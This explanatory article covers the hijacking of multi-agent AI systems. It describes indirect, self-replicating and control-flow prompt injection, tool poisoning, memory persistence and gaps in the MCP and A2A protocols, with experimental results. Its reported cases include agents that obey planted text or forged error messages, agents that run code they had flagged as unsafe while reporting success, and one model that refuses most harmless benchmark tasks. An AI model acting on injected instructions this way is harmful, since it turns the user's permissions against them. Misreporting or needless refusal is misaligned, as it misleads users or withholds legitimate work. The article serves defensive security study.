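# Hijacking of AI agents through weak interfaces in multi-agent systems

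## What is a multi-agent system, and what does it mean to hijack one?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that pass tasks and results to one another to carry out a request. An agent is a large language model that has a goal and a set of tools and chooses its own next steps. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, for example to fetch a web page, query a database or run a program. Hijacking such a system means making it pursue an attacker's aim with the permissions of the person it works for. An attacker can do this without a password or access to the machine, by placing text where one of the agents will read it.

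Text has this power because a language model works only from its context window, which is the text (and, in some models, images or sound) that it takes in before producing its next output. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results so far are all in that window together.

Developers use several agents because specialists with their own tools are more likely to finish a complex job than a single agent (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*). Some systems call their agents in a fixed order. Others have an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task and decides at each step which agent acts next.

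### One harmless request

Suppose a user asks a small system to summarise a web page and save the result. The orchestrator sends the browsing agent a short instruction with the page's address. The browsing agent calls a tool that fetches the page, and the page's text enters its context window. It writes a summary and returns it to the orchestrator, whose own context window now contains both the summary and the user's request. The orchestrator determines that the next step is to save the summary, so it passes the summary and a file name to a file agent. The file agent calls a tool that writes to the disk, receives confirmation, and reports success. The orchestrator then tells the user that the job is done.

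Nothing has gone wrong, but the user wrote only one sentence of the text that passed through the system. A stranger wrote the web page, software produced the confirmation, and models wrote the rest, some of it based on the web page. The file agent can write anywhere the user's account can.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of text in such an exchange. Data is the content itself, here the page and the summary. Metadata is information about the work, such as status reports, error messages and progress notes. The orchestrator chooses its next step largely from the metadata. If the browsing agent had reported that the page would not load, the orchestrator might have tried another address or another agent. This ability to adapt makes multi-agent systems useful, but it also lets a false error message change what they do.

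### How MCP and A2A carry the text

The browsing agent needs a standard way to connect to its tool. The most widely used standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of MCP component: hosts, servers and clients. The host is the application the user runs, such as a coding assistant. It holds the conversation and handles the connection to the model. A server offers tools, and may run on the user's machine or someone else's. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server, and each client communicates only with its own server.

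In the exchange described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client asks the server for a list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a schema that fixes the form of the inputs, and a tool description, which states in plain language what the tool does. The model selects a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends this tool call to the server, and the server's result goes back to the model. The client should also pass the server's error messages to the model so that it can correct a mistake, such as a date in the wrong format, and retry. An agent therefore reads text from the server both before and after it uses a tool.

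Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But the context window does not separate text by server. The host gathers text from all its clients, and the protocol lets the application's developer decide how to manage it.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, covers connections between agents. Suppose the file agent in the example belonged to an outside storage company. The orchestrator would first read its Agent Card, a document, usually at a fixed web address, that states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The orchestrator would then send a message, and the remote agent would normally open a task, a unit of work with an identifier, a history and a status such as "working" or "completed". The task's output is called an artifact. Ghumare (2026),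 in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the remote agent is opaque, meaning that the caller cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan. The orchestrator would therefore have to rely on the storage company's agent to report that the file was safe.

Two details of A2A are relevant to hijacking. First, an orchestrator chooses among remote agents by the skills listed on their cards, so an agent's description of itself helps determine whether it gets the work. Second, A2A gives every message the role of either "user" or "agent", and the caller has the "user" role even when it is another agent acting on somebody's behalf.

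### Data, instructions and the confused deputy

All of this text reaches a model as one sequence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the consequence by comparing it with SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, December 2025). Developers learned to stop this with parameterised queries, which put the visitor's input in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command. A language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from material to work on. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the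 model may well treat that line as an instruction.

Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to prioritise its real instructions and by marking outside text as data. David C regards these measures as imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Model Context Protocol (2026) likewise warned on the project's blog that models cannot reliably separate what the user wants from what an attacker has written into an email or a web page. Both judgements concern the model itself, and ordinary software around it can still restrict what its output can trigger.

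The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the typical case was a user typing something to override the developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read while working for somebody else. They tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions hidden in a comment in the page's code were enough to steer it, and in most cases it kept following them for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended a session if a user typed a known trick for breaking its rules, but it accepted the same sort of text from a web page. The product has changed many times since, but attackers still use this route.

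Computer security already had a name for this kind of hijacking, the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler was serving two masters, with some authority from each and "no way to keep them apart".

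A confused deputy is a trusted component that someone tricks into using its authority for a party who lacks it. The file agent in the example could easily become one, because it can write to the user's disk and the web page's author cannot. If text on the page determines what the agent writes and where, the page's author is in effect using the user's permission. Tymshare's programmers patched their compiler by letting it specify whose authority it was using for each file, though Hardy thought the patch clumsy and came to prefer a different system of permissions. A language model is harder to patch because it cannot reliably identify whose request it is carrying out, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

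### Four attacks that are easy to mix up

Writers on AI security use several terms for this family of attacks, sometimes interchangeably. The table below builds on a comparison by Triedman and colleagues.

| Attack | Who attacks | Who is harmed | What the attack changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | The user | Mostly other people, through what the model produces | What the model is willing to produce |
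| Indirect prompt injection | Somebody who controls content that the agent reads | The user | One agent's reasoning and actions |
| Self-replicating injection | Somebody who controls content that the first agent reads | The user, and anybody else whose agents the text reaches | The output of one agent after another, each of which passes the instructions on |
| Control-flow hijacking | Somebody who controls content that any agent reads | The user | Which agents act, in what order and to do what |

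In jailbreaking, unlike the other attacks, the user is the attacker. Developers defend against it mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. This training protects less against injection, because the injected request may be an ordinary one, such as forwarding an email, that would be harmless if it came from the user.

Self-replicating injection adds a copying step. In the attack described in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), the attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a PDF. The agent that reads them drops its own task, does whatever the instructions assign to an agent of its type, and repeats the instructions in its output, where the next agent reads them. To steal data, a web-reading agent picks up the text, a database agent adds confidential records to it, and a coding agent sends the records to the attacker. *Prompt Infection* tested this on GPT-3.5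 Turbo and GPT-4o, both long superseded, so its success rates are out of date. This kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Instructions that copy themselves can combine the three even when each belongs to a different agent, so dividing them among agents is less safe than it looks.

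The same copying can carry an attack from one person's system to another's. Greshake and colleagues had already shown a simulated email assistant that read a poisoned message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded it to them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent frameworks without human involvement.

Control-flow hijacking exploits the coordination between agents. In the simplest case that Triedman and colleagues describe, a user asks to see a file whose contents imitate an error message, claiming that the file will open only if it is run as a program. The file-reading agent returns this text, the orchestrator looks for a way around the apparent error as it would with any other, and the code-running agent runs the attacker's code. Each agent has done roughly its normal job. The attack is delivered in the same way as indirect prompt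 injection, through hostile content that an agent reads. But Triedman and colleagues report that known indirect injections almost never got these same systems to run malicious code, while the false error often did. The separate name is also useful in practice, because a developer who tests each agent alone and finds that it resists injection has not yet tested how the orchestrator responds to a false report.

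### Where hostile text gets in

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, list 14 attack routes against a six-agent system and sort them into user input, tool outputs, messages between agents and manipulation of the orchestrator. When the user is the victim, it helps to sort them by who controls the text instead.

Content from outside is the widest opening, because anyone can write it. An attacker can publish a web page and wait for an agent to retrieve it, or email someone whose assistant reads their mail. Triedman and colleagues also delivered their attack through images and audio. The tool that fetches the content does not have to be malicious. Model Context Protocol reports a demonstration in which the hostile text was the description of a calendar event. A calendar server passed it along, and a second tool in the same session could run code.

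Attackers can also reach an agent through a tool itself, if they make it, operate it or have broken into it. They then control the tool's description, results and error messages, so they don't need a poisoned web page. The description enters the agent's context window before any call, so a tool can influence an agent that never uses it.

Attacks can also come from other agents. An attacker may have already hijacked another agent in the system, or a remote agent may have been malicious from the start and advertised itself with an attractive Agent Card. Paul and Nandy point out that filters at the edge of a system never inspect the messages its agents send one another. An agent's output can also copy the format of a system-level message, which may lead the receiving agent to give it too much weight.

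Stored memory lets an attack outlast the session it began in. Greshake and colleagues gave a GPT-4 application a simple store for notes, then used an injection to make it save part of the attacker's instructions there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It then read the note and was back under the attacker's control. Memory here includes any file that an agent may open again, such as the summary in the harmless example. If the page's author got an instruction into that summary, it will still be there when another agent reads the file next month, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger's web page.

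## What do the protocols leave open, and why does it matter that they differ?

Developers and researchers call agent protocols "non-standardised" in two senses. The first is that A2A is one of several competing protocols. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a Linux Foundation project, uses ordinary web requests. CORAL connects agents through a central server and lets them pay one another over a blockchain. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is for agents that meet on the open internet, and Agora lets agents work out a message format between themselves. The protocols also differ in how an agent proves its identity. An A2A agent presents a token from a login service, a CORAL agent uses a blockchain wallet, and an ACP agent presents either a token or a certificate (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*).

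In the other sense, a single protocol works differently from one product to the next because its specification leaves some choices to the developer. Specifications use fixed words to show how much choice the developer has. A "must" is a requirement, a "should" is a strong recommendation that the developer can set aside for a good reason, and a "may" is a free choice. Under MCP, for example, an application "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, so two assistants can both follow the specification even if only one of them asks.

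When a protocol leaves choices open, some products have weaker checks than others, and an attacker can look for those products. Competing protocols also help an attacker, because agents have to move text from one protocol to another, and information that the first one carried can be lost.

### Seven gaps in MCP, before and after July 2026

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned about the choices MCP leaves to developers. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) compares MCP with early web protocols, which were also flexible and gave developers little guidance on safe use. The agency judged that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed, and that MCP's safety depends on how carefully each developer works.

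The NSA was writing about the November 2025 specification. On 28 July 2026 MCP's maintainers released a new one, and Model Context Protocol (2026) describes its main change as a "stateless" core. Previously, a client and a server opened with a handshake and then shared a session, a continuing connection with its own identifier. Now each request is independent and carries the details the server needs to process it, so any copy of a server can answer any request. This makes large services easier to run. Descope, a company that sells login systems for agents, says in *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* (2026) that the change was made for operational reasons, not for security. Even so, the revision affects most of the gaps on the NSA's list.

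| Gap that the NSA listed | State after the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| Authorization is optional | Still optional, but stricter where developers include it |
| No defined link between a session and an identity | Sessions are gone; server developers must tie stored data to the right user |
| Open-ended data formats | Still open, and slightly more flexible than before |
| Approved servers can change without notice | Still open |
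| No set lifetime for access tokens | Some rules exist, but none sets a duration |
| Products behave inconsistently | Some rules are tighter; old and new versions will coexist for at least a year |
| Thin audit logs | Logging is still a recommendation; a convention for linking logs is new |

Authorization is the check that a caller may use a server. Without it, anyone who can reach the server can call its tools directly, without having to trick a model. The NSA found that many MCP products omit even authentication, the check of who is calling. Products that do have a login often fail to separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. The agency's example is a developer who puts up a weather server with no restrictions and later reuses it for sensitive data. Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that Censys, a company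 that scans the internet, found 12,520 publicly exposed MCP services in late April 2026. An exposed service may still require a login, so the count does not show how many could be used without one.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July specification, keeps this check optional but tightens the rules for developers who include it. One client may deal with dozens of login services, and an attacker who runs one of them could trick the client into sending it a login code from another. When a login service sends its identity, the client must now compare it with the identity it expected before using the code. The client can still accept a service that sends no identity, provided the service has never indicated that it would. The maintainers expect to remove that exception in a future version.

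The old specification also left it to each developer to tie a session to a particular user. An attacker who obtained the identifier of a poorly protected session could impersonate the real client and send instructions. The July revision removed sessions, so those identifiers no longer exist. But some servers still have to keep information between calls. A shop's server, for example, needs to track which basket the agent is filling. It now creates a handle, such as a basket number, and gives it to the model, which includes it in the next call like any other input.

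Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. A server should store the basket under both the handle and the user's verified identity, and reject anyone else who presents that handle. A stolen handle is then useless without the user's login. A server with no login can check only the handle, which Model Context Protocol describes in this case as "necessarily a bearer token", meaning that anyone who holds it can use it. Developers of such servers are advised to make the handle long, random and short-lived. The revision has therefore closed this gap only for servers that check identity and follow the advice.

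The NSA objected that MCP carries structured objects whose contents many products barely check. This gives attackers fields in which to hide a command or an instruction that the receiving software will pass along. In one of the agency's examples, open-source agents ran tool inputs without cleaning them, so attackers could execute their own commands through a legitimate interface. The July revision gives developers more freedom over data formats. According to Model Context Protocol's list of changes, the schemas that describe a tool's inputs and outputs can now use a wider range of rules, and a structured result can take any form that JSON can express. The revision also limits how much work a complicated schema can cause.

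The specification requires servers to validate their inputs and sanitise their outputs, and says clients should validate results before a model reads them. This validation stops malformed data and some code injection, but does much less against hijacking. A schema can limit a text field to 200 characters, but it cannot establish whether the text is a weather report or an instruction to the model.

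Another gap is that, according to the NSA, a server can often change its abilities or its access to data after the user has approved it, without needing a new approval. An attacker can therefore publish a harmless server, wait until people trust it and then alter it. The agency describes a demonstration in which a malicious server had an innocent tool description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description steered the client into leaking messages from a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. Researchers call this technique tool poisoning.

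The July specification still lets a server's tool list change. A server that has declared that it announces changes should send a notice, but only subscribed clients receive it, and the rules on tools do not require the client to ask the user again. These notices help when the server is honest, but a malicious server can choose not to send them, so the client has to protect the user by comparing the current tool descriptions with the ones the user approved.

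An access token is a string that a client sends with each request to show that it has permission. A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or somebody cancels it. The NSA complained that the core specification required nothing about how developers should renew, cancel or limit the reuse of tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) sets two rules. Login services should issue short-lived tokens, though no rule defines "short". They must also keep replacing refresh tokens, which clients use to obtain new access tokens, when the client is a program that cannot keep a secret, such as an app on the user's own computer. The project's summary of changes since November 2025 mentions neither rule, so both may be older than the NSA's paper. If they are, the paper overstated the gap. Short lifetimes do little against a hijack in progress, because the hijacked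 agent is already using the user's valid token.

The complaint about inconsistent behaviour covers both software and models. In software, an attacker can exploit a check that one component skips because it assumes another has done it. For example, two servers can each offer a tool called "search", and the NSA reports that attackers have used such collisions to get their own code loaded in place of the intended tool. MCP's rules call only for tool names to be unique within one server. A client that combines several servers should tell the tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each name, but according to the specification, even the servers' own names may not be unique.

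The July revision removes some differences. Servers must now mark whether a result is complete or needs more input, and they should list their tools in a fixed order. But features that the maintainers have marked for removal will keep working for at least twelve months, and clients will encounter servers that follow the older rules. No protocol can remove the variation that comes from models. In the NSA's example, one travel agent connects a request to an earlier email about holiday plans, while another treats the request as new. An attacker who can place material in the earlier context may be able to push the first agent towards an unsafe choice.

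Finally, the NSA found that many products keep no logs or record very little. That helps attackers go unnoticed and leaves victims unable to reconstruct which text led to which action. The July revision phases out MCP's own logging feature and directs developers to OpenTelemetry, a general system for recording what software does. It also documents how to attach a trace identifier to a request, so investigators can join the records of several components. Clients should log tool use, but they aren't required to. Even a good trace, which can show that an agent fetched a web page and then wrote a file, doesn't identify which sentence on the page caused the model to write the file.

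The revision clearly fixed one weakness that the NSA raised outside this list. MCP used to let servers send requests to clients on their own initiative, reversing the usual pattern, so a malicious server could interrupt the user at any moment with a false prompt. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a server can request more information only in its reply to a client's call, and the client then repeats the call with the answer. A malicious server can still ask for a password this way, but it has to wait until the agent calls it.

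### Did the revision make MCP less safe?

The title of Kale's article puts the criticism most strongly, saying that a planted prompt can now become a stolen credential. Kale, who builds agent systems for businesses, argues that a handle is only a string in the conversation, so anyone who can insert or read text there can exploit it. The security company Backslash Security similarly contrasts the old session identifier, which travelled in a web header the model could not read, with the handle, which is part of a tool call the model can read. MCP's maintainers regard this visibility as an advantage, because the model can pass the handle from one tool to another.

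Kale is right about servers with no login, and about servers whose developers forget to check who owns a handle. On a server that follows the project's rules, a stolen handle is useless to a thief because the server checks that it belongs to the caller. The same check stops an attacker from planting a handle from their own account in somebody else's conversation. It cannot stop injected text from making an agent use the wrong one of the user's own handles, for example to confirm a draft payment that the user wanted to delete, because that request comes from the right user with a valid token. This is an ordinary confused-deputy attack, and sessions would not have prevented it either.

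Descope's more precise criticism concerns who creates the identifier. The earlier specification advised developers to store session data under the user's identity, and the new one repeats that advice for handles almost word for word. But a session identifier belonged to the protocol and looked like something to protect, whereas a basket number used as a handle looks like business data, so a developer may never think of it as a security risk. Descope says a second duty has moved to developers in the same way. Servers could borrow the client's language model through a feature called Sampling, but the maintainers are phasing it out. A server that needs a model must therefore hold its own key to one, which gives attackers another secret to steal.

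In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the internet security company Akamai credit the revision with ending session hijacking and unprompted server requests and with strengthening logins, but they also describe several gaps that developers will have to close themselves. They worked from the release candidate of May 2026, and the final version weakens at least one of their objections. When a server pauses a call to ask a question, it can give the client a state object, a record of the unfinished work, to send back with the answer. An attacker who edits this record might be able to take over another user's workflow. They objected that the specification warned developers about this but left them to devise the protection. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, says the final version requires servers to treat the returned record as attacker-controlled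 and makes protection against tampering mandatory.

Two of their other concerns involve information that travels alongside a request. A client can attach unsigned metadata to almost any message. An attacker could add a field to claim administrator rights, though this would work only if the server's developer had chosen to trust such fields. The new version also copies the name of the requested tool into a web header, so a company's gateway can block forbidden tools without reading the whole message. If the header and the message name different tools, the gateway may approve a harmless request while the server carries out a dangerous one. The specification defines an error for this mismatch, but it helps only if the receiving software compares the two names.

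The last concern is that a server could deceive users. An extension called MCP Apps lets a server supply a small interactive page, such as a form or dashboard, that appears inside the user's AI application. The application has to confine the page so that a malicious script cannot take over everything around it. But the script could still display a fake password request inside its own panel and send the reply to the attacker. Users may well trust a form in a familiar assistant more than one on an unknown website.

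Akamai, Backslash Security and Descope all sell products for these problems, and Zavodchik and colleagues describe possible attacks rather than ones they had observed. Their technical points are still easy to check against the specification. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) reasonably argues that the protocol itself is not becoming more vulnerable, but that developers have more ways to make mistakes when they build servers on it. The July version leaves careful developers better off, but careless ones lose a few protections that the old protocol supplied and must build more themselves.

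### What a comparison of rival protocols found

Developers can choose between protocols, so it would be useful to know which is safest. In November 2025, Louck and colleagues tried to find out using a list of 14 vulnerabilities that covers authentication, authorization, integrity (whether anyone has altered a message on the way), confidentiality and availability. They tested the official implementation of CORAL and a version of ACP that used ACP's software kit. They assumed an attacker who could intercept traffic, reuse tokens and forge metadata, but who had not fully taken over the language model.

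CORAL had the stronger design, which validated messages in transit and kept sessions apart. But its public implementation had serious authentication and authorization failures at the gateway that streams messages to agents. ACP's weakness was in its design, which lets developers sign each part of a message to reveal tampering but does not require it. With strict settings off, the tests produced altered messages and data leaks. Louck and colleagues recommend combining CORAL's architecture with mandatory signatures.

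The study is less useful for choosing between A2A and its rivals, because the team assessed A2A only from published literature, without running it. CORAL's failures were also in one implementation, which its developers could fix without changing the protocol. The result for ACP is likely to hold for longer, and it matches the NSA's complaint about MCP that developers often leave out optional protections. Even a protocol that does well on all five properties could still let a verified sender pass on, unaltered, an instruction that originated on a stranger's web page.

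### What gets lost between two protocols

Many agents use both MCP and A2A in a single task. Suppose the orchestrator from the earlier example sends its summary to the outside storage company's agent. The web page reached the system as an MCP tool result, but the orchestrator's model writes a new A2A message containing the summary, and three kinds of information can disappear in the process.

One is the text's origin. While the text was a tool result, the host could tell which server had supplied it. In the A2A message, it has the caller's "user" role, even though a stranger may have written some of it. The storage company's agent cannot see the web page or the tool that fetched it. Unless the orchestrator's developer adds a record of where the text came from, it looks like the customer's own request.

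A warning that content is confidential can also be lost between agents. An MCP server can attach optional notes to a piece of content about its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but none of these notes marks it as confidential. If a document begins with the word "confidential", that word is ordinary text and reaches the next agent only if the model copies it. A model that summarises the document may well omit the word but include the confidential information.

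The third is permission. An MCP access token is valid for one server, which must reject tokens meant for others and must not pass its own along. This rule stops one service from using a customer's token to act as that customer at another service. But it also means the second service receives a separate token, which need not record what the user allowed under the first. A user may have let the orchestrator read customer records to answer a question, without meaning to let it send them to another company. The storage company's agent cannot tell from a valid login that the user would have objected. The NSA uses the term "unverified task propagation" for tasks that travel between components in this way, without a proper check of their origin, scope or intent.

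An attacker can use these losses to reach a system they could not otherwise reach. In network security, pivoting means using one compromised machine to get to others behind it. Protocol pivoting does the same with an agent that uses several protocols. The attacker who wrote the web page cannot log in to the storage company and has no A2A connection to it, but the page's text can enter through an MCP tool. If that text leads the orchestrator to send a request, the orchestrator sends it over A2A with the user's login. Both protocols work as intended, since the MCP server returns the page it was asked for and the storage company receives a valid token from a known customer.

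An attack can also move in the other direction, from A2A to MCP. A malicious remote agent might return an A2A artifact claiming that the user has already approved a deletion, and the local agent might then call an MCP tool that deletes the files. Testing each protocol alone would miss both attacks. In *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, Mahapatra (2026) credits a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, with describing this risk and notes that other researchers have since built formal models of it.

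Mahapatra ran a controlled test of how a label on a record affects what crosses the boundary. An agent read a customer record through a local MCP tool, then chose whether to send a message to a remote A2A agent or stop. The record contained six invented values, including a name, an email address, an internal note and a login credential. Its first line marked it as confidential, marked it as public and fine to share, or was missing, while the rest of the record stayed the same in substance. The agent's standing policy forbade it to send confidential, internal or sensitive content unless the user or the task had explicitly authorised this.

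Mahapatra ran all three versions of ten such records four times on each of four models, for a total of 480 trials. A trial counted as a leak if any of the six values appeared word for word in the outgoing message.

| Model | Leaks with a confidential label | Leaks with no label | Leaks with a public label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
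| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Three of the four models leaked more often when the record had a public label, and for Claude Sonnet 5 this was true of all ten records. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely sent a message unless the record had a public label, but every message it sent contained at least one of the values. GPT-5.6 Luna sent a message in at least 36 of 40 trials under every label and usually left the values out. Terra sent a message in about half or more of its trials and never copied a value. The test checked only for exact matches, so it would have counted a message that paraphrased the internal note as clean.

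The test does not show whether confidential labels protect records, because models leaked unlabelled records so rarely that a warning had almost nothing to reduce. The public label is more interesting for security. Sharing a record whose first line permitted it is defensible, but that line was part of the data, not an instruction from the user, and it sat above a login credential and an internal note. The test involved no attacker, but someone who could edit a record's first line might be able to declassify it without writing anything that looks like an injected command. The test covers ten invented records in one set-up, with the models at low reasoning effort, so its percentages are not estimates of how often deployed agents leak.

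Mahapatra also tested the reverse route, with a remote agent that falsely claimed a change had been approved and told the local agent to make it. In 319 usable trials, no model asked for a tool that would have changed anything. Mahapatra does not count this as evidence of resistance, because the models never asked for such a tool in the harmless control trials either, and the task may have given them too little reason to. The false approval still affected Claude Sonnet 5, which chose to stop in 95% of the control trials but only 25% of the false-approval trials, where it often ran a read-only diagnostic tool instead.

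## How can a web page or a file redirect a whole team of agents?

The orchestrator plans from its agents' reports, so a web page or file that causes one agent to report falsely can also misdirect agents that never read it. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues named this attack control-flow hijacking, formally defined it and tested it on three open-source frameworks.

### The attack as a change of route

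They define a multi-agent system as a directed graph, MAS = (A, C), where A is the set of agents, A₁ to Aₙ, and C is the set of connections between them. For example, c₁,₂ is the connection from agent 1 to agent 2. At each time step, some agents write text and take an action. The output of an action helps determine which connection the system follows next. The action trace is the list of these actions in order, with the outputs that link them.

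Suppose a user asks what a file contains. The normal trace is short:

orchestrator asks → file agent reads the file → orchestrator answers the user

An attack is a document, written d′, that replaces everything in the trace after an agent has read it. If d′ is the false error message from the earlier example, which claims that the file opens only as a program, the trace becomes:

orchestrator asks → file agent reads the file → orchestrator asks for the file to be run → code agent runs it

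The two traces begin identically, and the hijacked one uses only connections that the developer built for ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't have to break into any agent or forge any message. The attacker also doesn't have to plan every step, because the definition allows the new part of the trace to be a goal in ordinary language, and the team then works out how to reach it.

### Why a false report works where a command fails

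Triedman and colleagues also asked the same systems directly to carry out the malicious action. GPT-4o refused in 72% of these trials and never ran the code. When the request came through a hostile web page, systems built on GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator.

A likely reason is that a bare command looks out of place in a file because it calls for an action the user did not request, whereas a false status report describes an obstacle, and the orchestrator's job includes getting around obstacles. The report also reaches the orchestrator as the file agent's output, in the same form as an honest report. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering. The file agent has become a confused deputy even though it described the file accurately.

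*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, mid-2025) tested 18 models with the same malicious command delivered in three ways. Seventeen models ran it when it was in the user's prompt, 15 when it was in a document that the agent retrieved, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Most models ran the command whichever way it arrived, so the informative cases are the few that refused it from a user or a document but ran it for another agent.

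Laundering can also hide the attack from a model that would otherwise have detected it. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a company assistant from an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email. The attacker planted text in a public table. When an employee with wider access asked an ordinary question, the text was meant to make the database agent fetch social security numbers and then make the orchestrator have them emailed to the attacker. With Claude Sonnet 4 in every role, none of the 3,000 attempts succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries, because GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted text in a way that hid its purpose from the orchestrator.

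### The 2025 experiment

Triedman and colleagues tested five orchestrators. Three came from Microsoft's AutoGen framework: Magentic-One, which keeps a ledger of the task's progress; Selector, which has no ledger; and Round-Robin, which calls the agents in a fixed order. The other two were the default orchestrators of Crew AI and of MetaGPT's data-analysis system. They ran these on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models.

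In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page. The page led the agents to download a file, and handling that file led them to try to run the attacker's program. The researchers wrote three versions of the false error and two wordings of the user's request. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs for each pairing of model and orchestrator. They had altered the code-running agent so that it recorded the attempt and stopped.

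| Orchestrator | Web attack, published average | Range across models | Older injection templates | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 33–88% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | 38–98% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 58% | 60–100% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 43–62% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 2–90% | 0% | 50% |

The published averages may understate how often the attack works. The average for Round-Robin is lower than all four of the rates it should summarise, and simple averages for the three AutoGen orchestrators would be roughly 67% to 77%. The rates for individual models are the better guide, and they vary widely. On MetaGPT, the attack worked in 90% of runs with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

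Attacks can succeed against Round-Robin even though an attacker cannot change the order in which the system calls its agents. The fixed order determines only which agent acts next. Each agent still decides what to do from the shared history, so the code-running agent can take its usual turn and run the wrong code.

Success also depended on the form of the attack. When the page carried both the false error and the program, average success on AutoGen fell to about 20%. A screenshot of the page, with no text that software could extract, still worked in 27% to 36% of runs. On Crew AI, the researchers also tried to steal personal data instead of taking over the machine. This took more steps and usually succeeded less often, in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and whether the attack came from a file or a page.

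In several runs, an agent recognised the danger, but the system kept pursuing the task and ran the code anyway. A coding agent on Crew AI wrote warnings into the malicious program but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead. Another Crew AI orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It practised on a dummy file, found that this was not what the user wanted, then went back to the real file and ran it. On AutoGen, the coding agent refused to write the malicious code, so the file agent wrote some itself, with a comment saying that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it.

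### Newer models resist commands better than forgeries

All four of those models date from 2024. For current models, the closest comparison is in a 2026 paper by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapts a standard injection benchmark so that an orchestrator shares the work among two to four specialist agents. Each model faced 949 attacks without any added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5.

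These figures make some models look safer than they are. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an attack rate of 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's task either. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero may be due to the particular attacks in the benchmark, and that attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every frontier model in large-scale tests.

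The benchmark mostly measures whether a model obeys planted instructions. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found that a forged record can mislead agents even if it contains no instructions. They tested two unmodified coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each of which can hand work to a cheaper model. The agents had to answer questions about invented facts from a folder of files, which always held the correct record and one or more forgeries. Each forgery could be spotted because it was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

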